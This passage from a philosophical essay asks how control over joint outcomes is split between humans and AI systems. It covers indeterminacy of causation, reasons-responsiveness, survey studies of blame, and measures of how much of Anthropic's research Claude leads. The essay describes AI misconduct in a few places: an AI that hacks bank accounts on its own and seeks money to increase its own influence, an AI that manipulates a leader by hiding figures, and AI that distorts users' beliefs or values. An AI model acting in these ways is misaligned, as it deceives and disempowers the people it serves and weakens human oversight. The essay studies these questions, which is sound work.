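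We also have to say what people must be able to reverse. A reset in Oberman's model restores the person's independence, but it doesn't undo what the AI has already steered her into or bring back skills she has lost through disuse. A government might quickly cancel its contract with an AI company, but have nobody left in the ministry who remembers how to set a hospital budget. Is the handover still reversible if retraining would take two years, or if it would take twenty? If going back gets harder gradually, "reversible" is as vague as "in control", and we can build a new sorites argument about it.

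Reversibility is therefore a good way to draw the line between human and AI control when we care about whether people can still change course, we have specified which powers they must be able to recover and how quickly, and they lose those powers abruptly. Suppose a leader has handed 500 matters to an AI, and a law lets parliament take them all back with a single vote. The law expires at midnight on 30 June 2040, after which the AI can block any such vote. A parliament that would have acted as soon as something went wrong loses a real form of control at midnight. If its members stopped checking on the AI years ago, the expiry doesn't change who controls the decisions, but it ends their last chance to take them back.

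## Can there be no fact about who was in control?

People can argue about who was in control in 2039 because the word "control" is inexact. The argument would end if everyone agreed that a leader stays in control until she has handed over exactly 500 matters. But some philosophers think that certain questions would have no answer even if every word in them were exact and we knew every fact, because the world itself leaves them unsettled. Philosophers call this metaphysical indeterminacy. If some joint outcomes have it, we could never find out who controlled them by improving our definitions or records.

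### One bullet and four soldiers

Bernstein thinks the puzzle of the two assassins is only about words, but she argues that some failures to act are different. Her main example comes from Sartorio. Jane is on a battlefield where four enemy soldiers are each about to kill one of her own. She has one bullet left, so she can save any one of her soldiers, but only one. She can't bring herself to choose, and all four of her soldiers die. The question is which deaths she caused.

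Bernstein argues that Jane caused exactly one death and that it is indeterminate which. Jane did not cause all four deaths, because at least three soldiers would have died whatever she did. She must have caused at least one, because firing would have saved someone. But nothing makes her the cause of one soldier's death rather than another's.

She then rules out the milder kinds of indeterminacy. More information wouldn't help, because we already know everything relevant, including that Jane had no favourite. Defining "cause" more precisely wouldn't help either. We could make "bald" more precise in several ways, but Bernstein sees no range of different causal relations between Jane and each soldier's death that more precise definitions of "cause" could pick out. The remaining possibility is that the indeterminacy is in the world itself. Kistler (2024), in *Vague and indeterminate causation*,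 adds that it doesn't go away with time. Whether someone will drink coffee or tea tomorrow may be open today, but it will be settled by the end of tomorrow, whereas Jane's case is still open after all four soldiers are dead.

So there can be a fact about how much someone contributed without a fact about which particular outcome they caused. Jane caused one death out of four, but no particular one. Similarly, if donating $100 would save exactly one life, a person who keeps the money fails to save one person, though there may be no fact about whom.

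In another version, Jane can shoot one enemy soldier and save one of her own, or shoot a propane truck, which would kill two enemy soldiers and save two of her own. She does neither, and neither shot was more likely than the other. Bernstein concludes that it is indeterminate whether Jane caused one death or two. If she had been more likely to shoot the truck, it would be settled that she would have saved two soldiers had she fired.

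### How a world could be unsettled

Bernstein borrows a model from *A theory of metaphysical indeterminacy* (Barnes and Williams 2009). The model uses a collection of complete descriptions of reality, each with an answer to every question. Normally exactly one description is correct and the rest are definitely wrong. If the world is unsettled, more than one description is not definitely wrong. In Jane's case there are four of these. In one she caused only the first soldier's death, in another only the second's, and so on. She caused exactly one death in all four, so that much is settled, but which death she caused differs from one description to the next.

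This resembles the supervaluationists' collection of acceptable lines, except that the candidates are ways for the world to be, not ways of making a word precise. Barnes and Williams also keep the ordinary rule that every statement is either true or false. In their example, it is indeterminate whether a foetus at a certain stage has the mental capacities of a person. They hold that the foetus is either a person or a non-person, with no third category in between, but that it is unsettled which.

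That sounds like ignorance. If one of the four descriptions of Jane is correct, it seems we just don't know which. Barnes and Williams reply that unsettledness is a feature of reality that nothing deeper explains, and that anyone who reads "unsettled" as "unknowable" is talking about something else. Their reply is consistent, but it doesn't give us a way to tell an unsettled fact from a hidden one in a particular case.

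Some philosophers doubt that it makes sense to say the world itself is indefinite. David Lewis held that only thought and language can be vague. On his view, the Australian outback is not one area with a blurry edge. There are many areas with slightly different edges, and nobody has bothered to decide which of them "the outback" names. Barnes and Williams answer that everyone, including young children, has a general notion of something being indefinite, and so can understand the idea of indefiniteness that comes from the world.

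Eklund (2011), in *Being Metaphysically Unsettled*, finds this defence too easy. We all understand "ambiguous" too, but that doesn't help us understand the claim that the world itself is ambiguous. Even so, he thinks worldly indeterminacy makes sense, because quantum physics or an open future might involve it. He also points out that Lewis was writing about vagueness. Jane's case isn't vague, since we can't turn it into a sorites paradox, so Lewis's remark about the outback doesn't refute Bernstein. Darby and Pickup (2019), in *Modelling deep indeterminacy*, accept that the world can be unsettled but argue that quantum mechanics may involve a deeper kind of indeterminacy that doesn't fit Barnes and Williams's model.

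### Other accounts of Jane

Sartorio instead thinks that Jane, in her own example, caused each of the deaths but not all of them together, because causes don't always add up. Bernstein replies that this makes people responsible for far too much. Suppose an official should have inspected one of 100 motorways but takes the day off, and bad road conditions lead to a fatal accident on all 100. On Sartorio's view he caused each of the accidents, although he could have prevented only one.

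Roberta Ballarin thinks that Jane caused one death or another without causing any particular death, much as you can owe someone a penny without owing them any particular penny. Bernstein objects that such an either-or event has no clear location, and asks what would stop us from saying that Jane caused "the first soldier's death or the destruction of the Eiffel Tower". These are real problems for Ballarin's view, but the penny comparison is still helpful because nobody thinks there is an unsettled fact about which penny you owe.

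Swanson, in *Indeterminacy in Causation*, agrees with Bernstein's verdict but reaches it by a separate argument about the logic of causation. In his example, two star players, Al and Betty, join different teams, the Angels and the Brewers, and neither team wins the championship. If they had played together, their team would have won, but they might have chosen either team. Swanson says it is indeterminate whether their playing apart caused the Angels' loss, and likewise for the Brewers. This lets him keep the principle that Sartorio gives up, that whatever causes each of two things causes both together. Playing apart caused one team's loss, but however we settle which team it was, it did not cause both losses. The same reasoning applies to Jane and her soldiers.

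Swanson leaves open whether the indeterminacy is in the world or in language, and he exposes a gap in Bernstein's argument by elimination, because "would have" may be inexact even if "cause" is exact enough. Suppose the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi had been compatriots. One could claim that Bizet would have been Italian, or that Verdi would have been French. Lewis held that both claims are false. Robert Stalnaker held that neither is true or false, and he attributed this to our language. Which soldier Jane would have saved is the same kind of question. Bernstein sides with Stalnaker about such ties, so she needs a reason to attribute the indeterminacy to the world rather than to language, as he did.

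Her argument also assumes that failing to do something can be a cause. In *Three Kinds of Causal Indeterminacy*, Hoffmann-Kolss (2024) gives a peacetime version, in which a janitor has time to repair the lights in one of four lecture rooms but stays in his office, and four classes are cancelled. She notes that if absences can't be causes, the indeterminacy disappears, because he then definitely caused none of the cancellations. Kistler explains that if causes must transfer something such as energy to their effects, an omission can make a difference without being a cause. But the question of which class would have taken place if the janitor had got up remains as open as before.

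### When several overseers do nothing

None of these examples is about control or AI, so applying them to joint outcomes is a further step. That step does less damage to facts about control than one might expect, because control is an ability. Suppose the leader has time to cancel one of four ward closures and cancels none. There may be no fact about which closure she caused. But she could have saved any one ward and no more, and that is a complete account of what she was able to do.

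Another of Bernstein's examples is closer to human and AI oversight. Any one of fifty doctors can press a button to give a patient life-saving medicine. None does, and the patient dies. Bernstein says it is indeterminate which doctor caused the death. Suppose a dangerous shipment is about to leave port, and three people and two AI systems all receive the same alarm. Any of the five could stop the shipment alone, but none does. If Bernstein is right, a person let the shipment go according to one complete description of reality, an AI did according to another, and it is indeterminate which description is correct.

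"All of them jointly" is a better answer. Bernstein rejects the claim that every doctor caused the death, because all fifty acting at once could not have saved the patient. But to find out whether one doctor's inaction mattered, we should leave the other forty-nine as they were and ask what would have happened if she had pressed the button. Bernstein accepts that the patient would have lived, and this is true of each doctor. It took fifty failures to kill the patient, just as it took two bullets to kill the strong victim, and nobody doubts that both bullets were causes. Each of the five overseers likewise definitely made a difference to the shipment, so by the stopping test the answer to "human or AI?" is "both".

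The puzzle also arises if no overseer can act alone. Bernstein imagines six people who could keep zombies out by moving furniture that takes exactly two people to lift. Nobody lifts it, and the survivors inside die. One person's effort would have changed nothing, and there is no reason to blame one of the fifteen possible pairs over the others. Bernstein says it is indeterminate which pair caused the deaths. Suppose, similarly, that stopping a shipment takes two of four overseers, two of them people and two AI systems, and none of them acts. Of the six possible pairs, one is all human, one is all AI and four are mixed. On Bernstein's view, it would be indeterminate whether the pair that let the shipment go was human, AI or mixed.

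Swanson warns against treating causes that were each enough alone like causes that were both needed. Stopping one assassin would have saved the strong victim but not the ordinary one, and calling both cases "joint" hides this difference. One alert overseer out of the four would not have been enough to stop the shipment, so no single overseer's inaction made the difference. We can still say that the four jointly failed to stop it, and add that any two of them could have. Investigators who know this, and know why each overseer did nothing, have what they need to improve the system. Asking which pair it was assumes that one particular pair let the shipment go. It seems more likely that no particular pair did than that one did and nobody can identify it.

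Real overseers are also rarely as alike as Bernstein's doctors. One of the AI systems may have been about to object, or one official may have been on duty while the others were asleep. If investigators can't find such differences, they may just lack the logs that would show them.

### When the reasons run out

Some writers on AI instead define control by whether a system's behaviour responds to human reasons. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) examines a framework by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven that has two conditions. The system must respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, and at least one person must understand what the system can do and appreciate their own responsibility for what it does.

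Kozlovski objects that reasons often fail to settle what to do. In one example, from Joseph Raz, someone is choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither need be better, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal. In another, an officer whose soldiers mutiny over unpaid wages may have good reasons either to negotiate or to punish them. A computer could give each reason a numerical weight and calculate an answer, but Kozlovski thinks it would have to invent a unit of measurement that may not exist.

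Suppose an AI recommends giving an organ to one patient instead of another, when the doctor's reasons support both and favour neither. The AI's choice followed her reasons if we mean that they allowed it, but not if we mean that they required it. The question has a definite answer on either meaning, so nothing is indeterminate so far.

Whether anything else is indeterminate depends on why the reasons don't settle the choice. Some philosophers think "better" is vague, so it may be neither true nor false that the first patient has the better claim. It may then also be neither true nor false that the AI chose as her reasons required. This indeterminacy would be in language, and the hospital could remove it by adopting a more exact standard, though its choice of standard might be arbitrary. Ruth Chang thinks such options are "on a par", which is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.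 If she is right, the reasons definitely favour neither patient. Chang adds that a person can then create a new reason for one option by committing herself to it.

We also can't tell much from a single choice about whether the AI responds to reasons. We need to know what it would have recommended if the other patient had clearly had the better claim. If it would still have chosen the first patient, it wasn't responding to the doctor's reasons, even though those reasons allowed its choice. The doctor may not know what the AI would have recommended, but there is usually a fact about it, which engineers could look for by changing the patients' details and running the system again.

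When a person's reasons allow several options, something else has to decide between them, and that may be the AI. Kozlovski warns that people in this position may be less inclined to contest a recommendation and so lose some ownership of their decisions. The AI's choices could also add up. Suppose the leader's AI breaks 200 ties a year over where to put clinics, always in favour of the larger town. She could reasonably have made any of these choices herself. But after five years, 1,000 of them have moved health care out of the countryside, and her reasons may count strongly against that. The AI clearly controlled the overall pattern, even though no single choice went against her reasons.

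Some theorists would forbid AI systems from making recommendations in such cases. Kozlovski notes that if the cases are common, this ban could make the systems much less useful.

### What would she have wanted otherwise?

Suppose the leader has taken an AI's advice on hospitals for ten years and now wants a few large ones instead of many small ones. The AI helps her build them. She gets what she wants, but we may doubt that she is in control if her preference came from the AI. To check, we would want to compare her present aims with a baseline, meaning the aims she would have had without the AI.

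We first have to say what "without the AI" means. She might have had no advice, advice from civil servants, or advice from another company's AI, and she might have ended up with different aims in each case. We can remove this ambiguity by choosing one case to compare against.

Suppose we choose civil servants. Some of them would have argued for large hospitals and others for small ones, and nothing determines who would have got the job of advising her. She might have wanted either. This is the problem of Bizet and Verdi again. On Lewis's view, it is false that she would have wanted large hospitals and also false that she would have wanted small ones. On Stalnaker's view, neither claim is true or false. Either way, no one aim is the aim she would otherwise have had, and an observer who knew everything about her couldn't supply it. This has a better claim to be a real gap in the facts than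 the organ or the fifty doctors, though the gap may come from the words "would have" and not from the world. (Oberman's model of an AI adviser avoids the difficulty by assuming from the start what the person would have done anyway.)

A baseline may seem to be missing only because nobody has looked for it. There may be a definite one if, for example, one official with well-known views was certain to get the job. Experiments could also help. Suppose a government randomly assigns 100 mayors to get advice from the AI and another 100 to get advice from civil servants. Afterwards, 70 in the AI group want large hospitals, compared with 40 in the other. That would be good evidence that the AI's advice makes people more likely to want large hospitals, but it would not show what any particular mayor, or the leader, would otherwise have wanted.

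We may not need a baseline to judge whether the leader's aims are her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's framework draws on a theory by Fischer and Ravizza, who ask whether a person's way of reaching a decision was her own. According to Kozlovski, their theory allows that drugs, brainwashing or manipulation can reduce a person's responsibility. An investigator could therefore look at what the AI told the leader over those ten years, and whether it hid figures that favoured small hospitals. If it did, we have good reason to say it manipulated her, even if there is no fact about what she would have wanted otherwise.

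## Do people judge control as all or nothing?

Ordinary people judge who was behind an outcome without first settling what causes are or whether the world can be indefinite. Several experiments have examined how they do this when a human and an AI act together. Participants judged how far each party caused an outcome or was responsible for it, but none were asked directly who was in control. The results still show whether people pick a single party or give graded answers.

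### The hacked bank

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies built around one story. An AI that millions of people use hacks hundreds of bank accounts and causes millions of dollars in losses. In the basic version, a user named Henry Brown asks the AI to "generate money quickly", and it decides by itself that hacking is the best way. Participants in the UK and the US scored Henry and the AI separately from 0 to 100 on causing the harm, blame and being able to foresee it. They also estimated how likely the harm would have been without Henry's contribution and without the AI's.

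In the first study, 50 people rated the AI 80.4 on average for causing the harm and Henry 42.2. Their ratings for blame were similar, at 78.4 for the AI and 45 for Henry.

The second study, with about 160 people, varied how much the AI decided. Henry either ordered it to break into the accounts, asked only for money, or just mentioned that he needed funds for a political campaign. In the last version, the AI concluded that money would increase its own influence and set out to get some. The third study, with another 160 people, swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and Henry did the hacking. These are the average scores for causing the harm:

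| Story | Henry | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Henry orders the hack, AI carries it out | 82.0 | 62.2 |
| Henry asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50.9 | 79.5 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hack | 48.0 | 78.1 |
| AI orders the hack, Henry carries it out | 84.4 | 56.3 |
| AI asks for money, Henry chooses to hack | 92.7 | 27.4 |

In four of the five stories, whoever chose hacking as the method gets the higher score, as the choice test would predict. The exception is the story in which the AI orders the hack. Participants may have thought Henry made a choice there too, because a person can refuse an order.

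Participants' causation scores did not differ significantly depending on whether the AI also chose the goal. This would be surprising if they had been scoring control as Chin and colleagues define it, since setting goals is half of that definition. The study could also have missed a small effect, because it had just over 50 people per version.

In every story in the table, the two average scores add up to more than 120, so participants weren't splitting a fixed total of 100 between Henry's part in the harm and the AI's. If a survey had made them divide 100 points, the scores in the first row would have become about 57 for Henry and 43 for the AI. Scores of 41 and 31 would have given the same result, even though they would mean that each party did much less.

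Adding other parties can still lower someone's score. In the fourth study, the AI's developer had failed to test it properly before release. When Henry asked only for money, participants gave the developer 81.8, the AI 73.3 and Henry 38.1. Henry had scored 50.9 in the second study, and Carro and Lagnado conclude that the developer's presence reduced his score. But the second study's story also mentioned his political campaign, which the fourth study's story left out. Henry scored 42.2 in the first study, which also left out the campaign, so the developer may have made little difference.

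The fifth study described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. The language model scored 68.7, the tool 78.4 and Henry 25.0. Henry's score is a large drop even from 42.2, although he had done exactly the same thing. Anyone who surveys people about human control should therefore consider how many parts the question divides the AI into.

### The same act by a human and an AI

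Participants gave Henry a higher score than the AI for playing the same part. For asking for money, he got 50.9 and the AI got 27.4. The gap was also more than 20 points for ordering the hack and for carrying out the order. It was smaller for choosing to hack and doing it, where Henry got 92.7 and the AI got 79.5.

Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see AI systems as less autonomous than humans. A person can ignore an AI that tells him to make money, whereas an AI is likely to act on a user's request, so Henry's request might have mattered more. But if participants had reasoned this way, they should have thought the hack more likely to happen without the AI's request than without Henry's. Their average estimates were 46.3 without the AI's request and 41.0 without Henry's, which is not a significant difference. Participants may instead hold humans to a different standard.

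The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of scores come from studies with different participants, whose average ages were 38 and 45. The stories also differ in more than the roles. For example, one describes Henry as "malicious", while its counterpart describes the AI as "rogue". The earlier research that Carro and Lagnado review is mixed. People blamed a robot less than a human in a farming story, but blamed automated vehicles more than the people using them.

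### What does a score of 50 mean?

Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people how far the leader controlled her government in 2039, from 0 to 100, and the average is 50. Perhaps everyone thinks she had moderate control. Perhaps everyone thinks she either had control or didn't, but answers 50 because they can't tell which. Or perhaps half answer 0 and half answer 100.

The right response depends on which of these possibilities is true. If people are in doubt, publishing the notes in the leader's safe should move their answers towards 0 or 100. If they think she had middling control, publishing the notes might not change anyone's answer. If they are split, they may be using different tests for control, and we should ask them which. A change in the average is just as hard to interpret. If it fell from 70 to 50 over five years, the leader might have lost control, or her AI might only have become harder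 to understand.

In the hacked bank case, most people did not treat causing the harm as all or nothing, at least when they had a slider that encouraged precise answers. Henry's average of 50.9 comes from 56 people, whose answers had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 29. If everyone had answered 0 or 100, the standard deviation would have been about 50. For it to be 29, at least 37 of the 56 must have chosen a number in between.

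It is harder to tell whether the ratings reflect degrees of control or doubt. Participants were told who decided what, so they had less reason to doubt the events. But they could still have been unsure whether asking for quick money counts as causing a bank hack, and Carro and Lagnado did not ask how confident they were. A survey about control should have separate questions for how much control someone had and how sure the participant is. A participant who answers 50 and is completely sure isn't expressing doubt, but might mean either that the leader had a moderate amount of control or that "in control" only half fits the leader.

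### How much people think they contributed

Researchers can check how well people judge their own part in a result they produced with a machine. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, compared the human share that their formula predicts for a perfectly rational person, the share they calculated from what people actually did, and how much people felt they had contributed.

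In the first experiment, 60 students in Tel Aviv played factory inspectors. For each item, they saw a rectangle and decided whether the item was defective. Defective items had longer rectangles on average, but some good items had long ones too. A square also turned red or green to show an automatic classifier's conclusion. Students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

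Half the students got rectangles that were easy to tell apart and half got difficult ones. Everyone judged 100 items with a classifier that was right 87 percent of the time and 100 with one that was right 69 percent of the time. After each set, they rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Rectangles | Classifier | Predicted share | Actual share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
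| Difficult | 69 percent right | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Difficult | 87 percent right | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Easy | 69 percent right | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Easy | 87 percent right | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

Students who had difficult rectangles and the better classifier made the largest error. They should have kept 12 percent of the decisions and left the rest to the classifier, but they overestimated their own ability and kept 46 percent. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the classifier. Taking a larger share of the decisions gave them less control over whether defective items got through.

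In a second experiment, 30 other students worked with difficult rectangles and made the same error, with an actual share of 43 percent against a predicted 12. These students also used an equally sensitive classifier that hardly ever missed a defective item but wrongly flagged 65 percent of the good ones. They rightly relied on it less, and their share rose to 85 percent, against a predicted 73. Their felt contribution rose from 2.3 to 4.2.

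The more students contributed, therefore, the more they generally felt they had contributed. Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.94 across the six combinations of student and classifier. But they had to rescale the two measures before comparing their sizes, so we can't tell whether a student who supplied 46 percent believed he had supplied about half. How much students felt they had contributed also depended more on how good they thought the classifier was than on how much they had actually contributed.

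The wording of the question probably mattered too. Students with difficult rectangles and the better classifier rated their own contribution at 2.5, but the same students averaged 4.3 when asked whether a human using that classifier "remains responsible" for the process. Douer and Meyer rescale these answers as well and conclude that people judge others much as they judge themselves. Another explanation for the gap is that "responsible" also suggests a duty, which someone can have while contributing very little.

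### One test for people and another for machines

In *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg showed 50 people 16 simulated trips in which a human and an AI tried together to drive to the human's workplace on time and failed. The human knew which roads were closed, and the AI knew where traffic was heavy. Partway through, the AI asked who should drive the rest of the way, and the human decided. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how responsible the human and the AI each were for the delay.

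The trips came in pairs that differed only in the traffic on a road the car didn't take. In one trip of each pair, the human would have arrived on time if they had made the other choice about who drove. In the other trip, they would still have been late. Participants held the human about 6.5 points more responsible when the other choice would have worked, but the uncertainty is wide enough to include no effect.

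The model that best predicted the human's average scores was based on whether the other choice would have worked and how strongly one would have expected her to make it. The best model for the AI's average scores needed only the length of time the AI had been driving, although those scores varied little from trip to trip. On average, then, people seem to apply something like the choice test to the human and the execution test to the AI.

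A survey average can fit a rule that few of the participants use. Here, the model that best predicted the average scores for the human was the best fit for only 3 of the 50 participants. For 21 participants, the best predictor was how long the human had driven.

People may also give an AI some responsibility while calling it a tool. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver whose car had an AI warning system. On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated the driver's responsibility for a crash 28 points lower when the system was on than when it was off, and the AI's 47 points higher. It made no difference whether the AI spoke or made the steering wheel vibrate. In a follow-up with 194 people, the system was not powered by AI, and switching it on did not lead participants to share responsibility between it and the driver in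 this way. Yet participants described both systems as tools. By Chin and colleagues' definition, a mere tool can't be in control of anything, so these people either used "tool" more loosely or thought that a party can share responsibility without any control.

An active AI scored 86 points higher when the driver avoided the crash than when the car crashed. Longin and colleagues call this an outcome bias, but there may be a good reason for it. A warning can help prevent a crash, and it is hard to see how it could help cause one. In *People hold smart AI assistants responsible for outcomes*, a news item from his university, LMU, Longin says such assistants remain "far from human standards". That fits the crashes, where the AI scored 68 points below the driver, but the two scored about the same when there was no crash.

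### Evidence about control or about a word

Suppose a poll finds that most people think the leader controls her country's dangerous exports. If the respondents know the facts, the poll is good evidence about what "in control" means, because a word's meaning depends at least partly on how people use it. But it is poor evidence about how many dangerous consignments she would stop if someone tampered with her AI, so we would have to test her to find that out. Similarly, we can learn what "tall" means by asking passers-by which men are tall, but we need a tape measure to find out how tall each man is.

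People who have worked with a system can know something about control itself. Douer and Meyer's students saw the result of every decision, and their sense of how much they contributed was roughly right. A civil servant who has watched the leader overrule her AI for years may also be a useful witness. But Carro and Lagnado invented Henry and everything he did, so their participants' answers could show only how people apply words such as "cause" and "blame" to facts they are given.

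Those words may be related to "control", but they don't mean the same thing. Carro and Lagnado draw on the psychologist Mark Alicke's theory that people blame someone according to how much personal control they think that person had. Personal control includes whether the person acted freely, how directly they caused the outcome, and whether they wanted and foresaw it. If Alicke is right, a blame score is indirect evidence of perceived control, but it combines all these factors. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people may assume humans keep ultimate control of AI, but acknowledge that they didn't measure this.

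In a more direct experiment, researchers could tell participants everything about the leader's middle years with the export licences, including how many bad recommendations she would have caught. They could then ask participants how much control she had, whether she was in control, and how sure they were of each answer. If participants agreed about how much control she had but still hesitated over whether she was in control, that would be good evidence that "in control" has borderline cases. It would not show whether the phrase lacks a sharp boundary or has one that nobody can find, because epistemicists, who hold the second view, would also expect people to hesitate.

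## What is lost when assessors must answer "human" or "AI"?

Carro and Lagnado asked participants to choose any number from 0 to 100 to rate how far Henry and the AI had caused the bank hack. An assessor recording who controlled a joint outcome may have only two boxes, "human" and "AI". If she must tick one even when the case is graded, disputed or borderline, she gives a forced binary answer.

Statisticians know part of what is lost when a judgment is reduced to two options. *The Cost of Dichotomization*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Jacob Cohen, examines what happens when researchers split a variable with many values into "high" and "low". If the variable follows a bell curve and they split it at the median, its correlation with another variable falls to about 80% of its original value.

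Suppose a researcher scores 400 public agencies by how much control their officials have over the agency's decisions. She finds a correlation of 0.50 between this score and how quickly each agency corrects its mistakes. Then she replaces the scores with "human" for the top half and "AI" for the bottom half, and the correlation drops to 0.40. The square of a correlation gives the fraction of the variation it accounts for, so control now seems to account for 16 percent of the variation in speed instead of 25. This reduces her ability to detect a connection about as much as dropping more than a third of the agencies from the study would. If she also sorts the agencies into "fast" and "slow" at the median, the correlation falls to 0.33.

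The median is the cheapest place to split a bell curve. In general, the correlation shrinks by the factor

φ(*c*) / √(*p*(1 − *p*))

where *p* is the fraction of cases above the line, *c* is the line's distance from the average in standard deviations, and φ(*c*) is the height of the bell curve at that point. At the median this is 0.399 / 0.5, or 0.80. If only the top 10 percent of agencies get a different label from the rest, the factor is 0.59, and if only the top 1 percent do, it is 0.27. So two boxes waste the most information when one of the labels is rare, as "AI" would be in the early years of a handover.

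These figures assume a bell curve. If nearly all agencies had either full human control or none, the two labels would lose very little information. But if people hand over control gradually, many agencies will be somewhere in the middle for a long time.

### Near the line

One rule counts the leader as in control of dangerous exports only if she holds back at least 95 of 100 consignments in ordinary years. If assessors applying this rule must answer "human" or "AI", they answer "human" for a leader who holds back 95 and "AI" for one who holds back 94, though the two differ by a single consignment. They also give the same answer for the leader who holds back 94 as for one who holds back 10.

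The label can also depend on luck. Suppose the leader has a 95 percent chance of stopping each consignment, independently of the others. She will stop fewer than 95 out of 100 in about 38 percent of years. An inspector who saw only the labels might conclude that she kept losing and regaining control.

Labels also distort timing by making a gradual change look sudden. If the leader keeps back 99 consignments in the first year and one fewer each year after that, assessors will answer "human" for the first five years and "AI" in the sixth. The number she keeps back falls by one in the sixth year, as it did in each of the four years before, but a historian who has only the labels will look for something that went wrong that year.

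Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions made primarily by AI. Suppose we could measure the AI's share of each decision, and it rose from 10 percent to 45 percent in every firm. The indicator would stay at zero. If the share then rose to 55 percent, the indicator would jump to 100 percent. People who relied on it to warn them of a gradual loss of influence would get no warning until the AI's share passed 50 percent.

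A form that offers only "human" and "AI" also can't record outcomes that nobody controls. If a flood of fake petitions leaves the leader unable to achieve anything, an assessor who rules out "human" has to tick "AI". Investigators might then spend months looking for a power-seeking AI system that doesn't exist.

### How much of its own development does Claude lead?

In early 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, divided people's use of Claude into two categories. According to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), 57 percent was "augmentation", in which the AI works with a person, and 43 percent was "automation", in which the AI performs the task itself. Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, said the distinctions between fully delegating a task and "batting the ball back and forth" were subtle.

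In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI does large chunks of the work under close human direction (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, an AI system would find a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution and put it into use without human involvement (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*).

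If we had to label each piece of this work "human" or "AI", we could put the line at any of these levels:

| Lowest level that counts as "AI" | Share of the work labelled "AI", August 2026 |
|---|---|
| AL3, AI collaborates | Over 90 percent |
| AL4, AI leads | 26 percent |
| AL5, AI is fully autonomous | None |

Each row is correct, and a newspaper could use any of them as its headline. Where the line is drawn also affects whether anything seems to have changed. With the line at AL4, a great deal changed in the six months after February 2026, when Claude led less than 1 percent of the work. With the line at AL5, all the work still counted as "human" in August.

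METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems and their risks, had already warned about this kind of problem when it reviewed a risk report that Anthropic published in February. It objected that the company's argument overlooked how AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it fully. In November, METR published the results of an investigation inside the company. According to thezvi's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimates that AI capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It thinks AI's work on AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. If that is right, someone who asked only whether AI had become fully autonomous would have been told "no" even though the pace of progress had roughly doubled.

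The ratings came from Claude. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model then judged the level of automation. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method.

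A sharp line makes small errors by the judge matter more. Since over 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or higher and 26 percent was at AL4, at least 64 percent was at AL3. If the judge was slightly too strict and a tenth of that work belonged at AL4, the share that Claude leads would be about 32 percent instead of 26. The share at AL3 or higher wouldn't change.

Counting hours gives yet another result. By August, the AI agents that Anthropic's employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. But the agents spent about 80 percent of their session time waiting for human input. If those hours include the waiting, the agents were active for only 1.2 hours for every hour an employee worked.

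None of these figures measures control. Even at AL4, a person writes the prompt and supervises the work. The human controls the result under the goal test, but Claude does under the execution test. Calling 26 percent of the work "AI-controlled" would replace a fairly clear claim about who does most of a task with an unclear one about who is in charge.

### Handing over personal decisions

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) also used a graded scale in *Who's in Charge?*, their study of what happens when ordinary people bring their problems to Claude. They say a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that she has false beliefs about it, makes value judgements that aren't true to her own values, or acts against those values.

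They illustrate this with someone who has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It might instead leave her with accurate facts but pressure her into putting economic needs ahead of the forest, against her own values. Or she might know the facts and what she values, but be short of time, ask the AI to write her public comment, and submit it even though it doesn't express her view. Something different went wrong in each case, so "the AI controlled her decision" would be a poor record of any of them.

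Sharma and colleagues also deny that deferring to someone is disempowering in itself. A patient who follows her doctor's advice may be getting exactly what she wants. An AI might write every word of a comment that precisely matches its user's opinion. An assessor who recorded only who wrote the comment would put this user in the same category as one whose opinion the AI had replaced.

Because conversations rarely reveal a person's values, the study mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. For actions, the potential is mild when a user asks "should I send this now?" but keeps the final say, moderate when the user regularly hands over some significant decisions, and severe when the user hands over many decisions in different areas of life.

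The researchers took 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small Claude model removed those that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest. Severe potential to distort a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was less common, but the rate for each was above 0.01 percent. When moderate cases are included, about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had the potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

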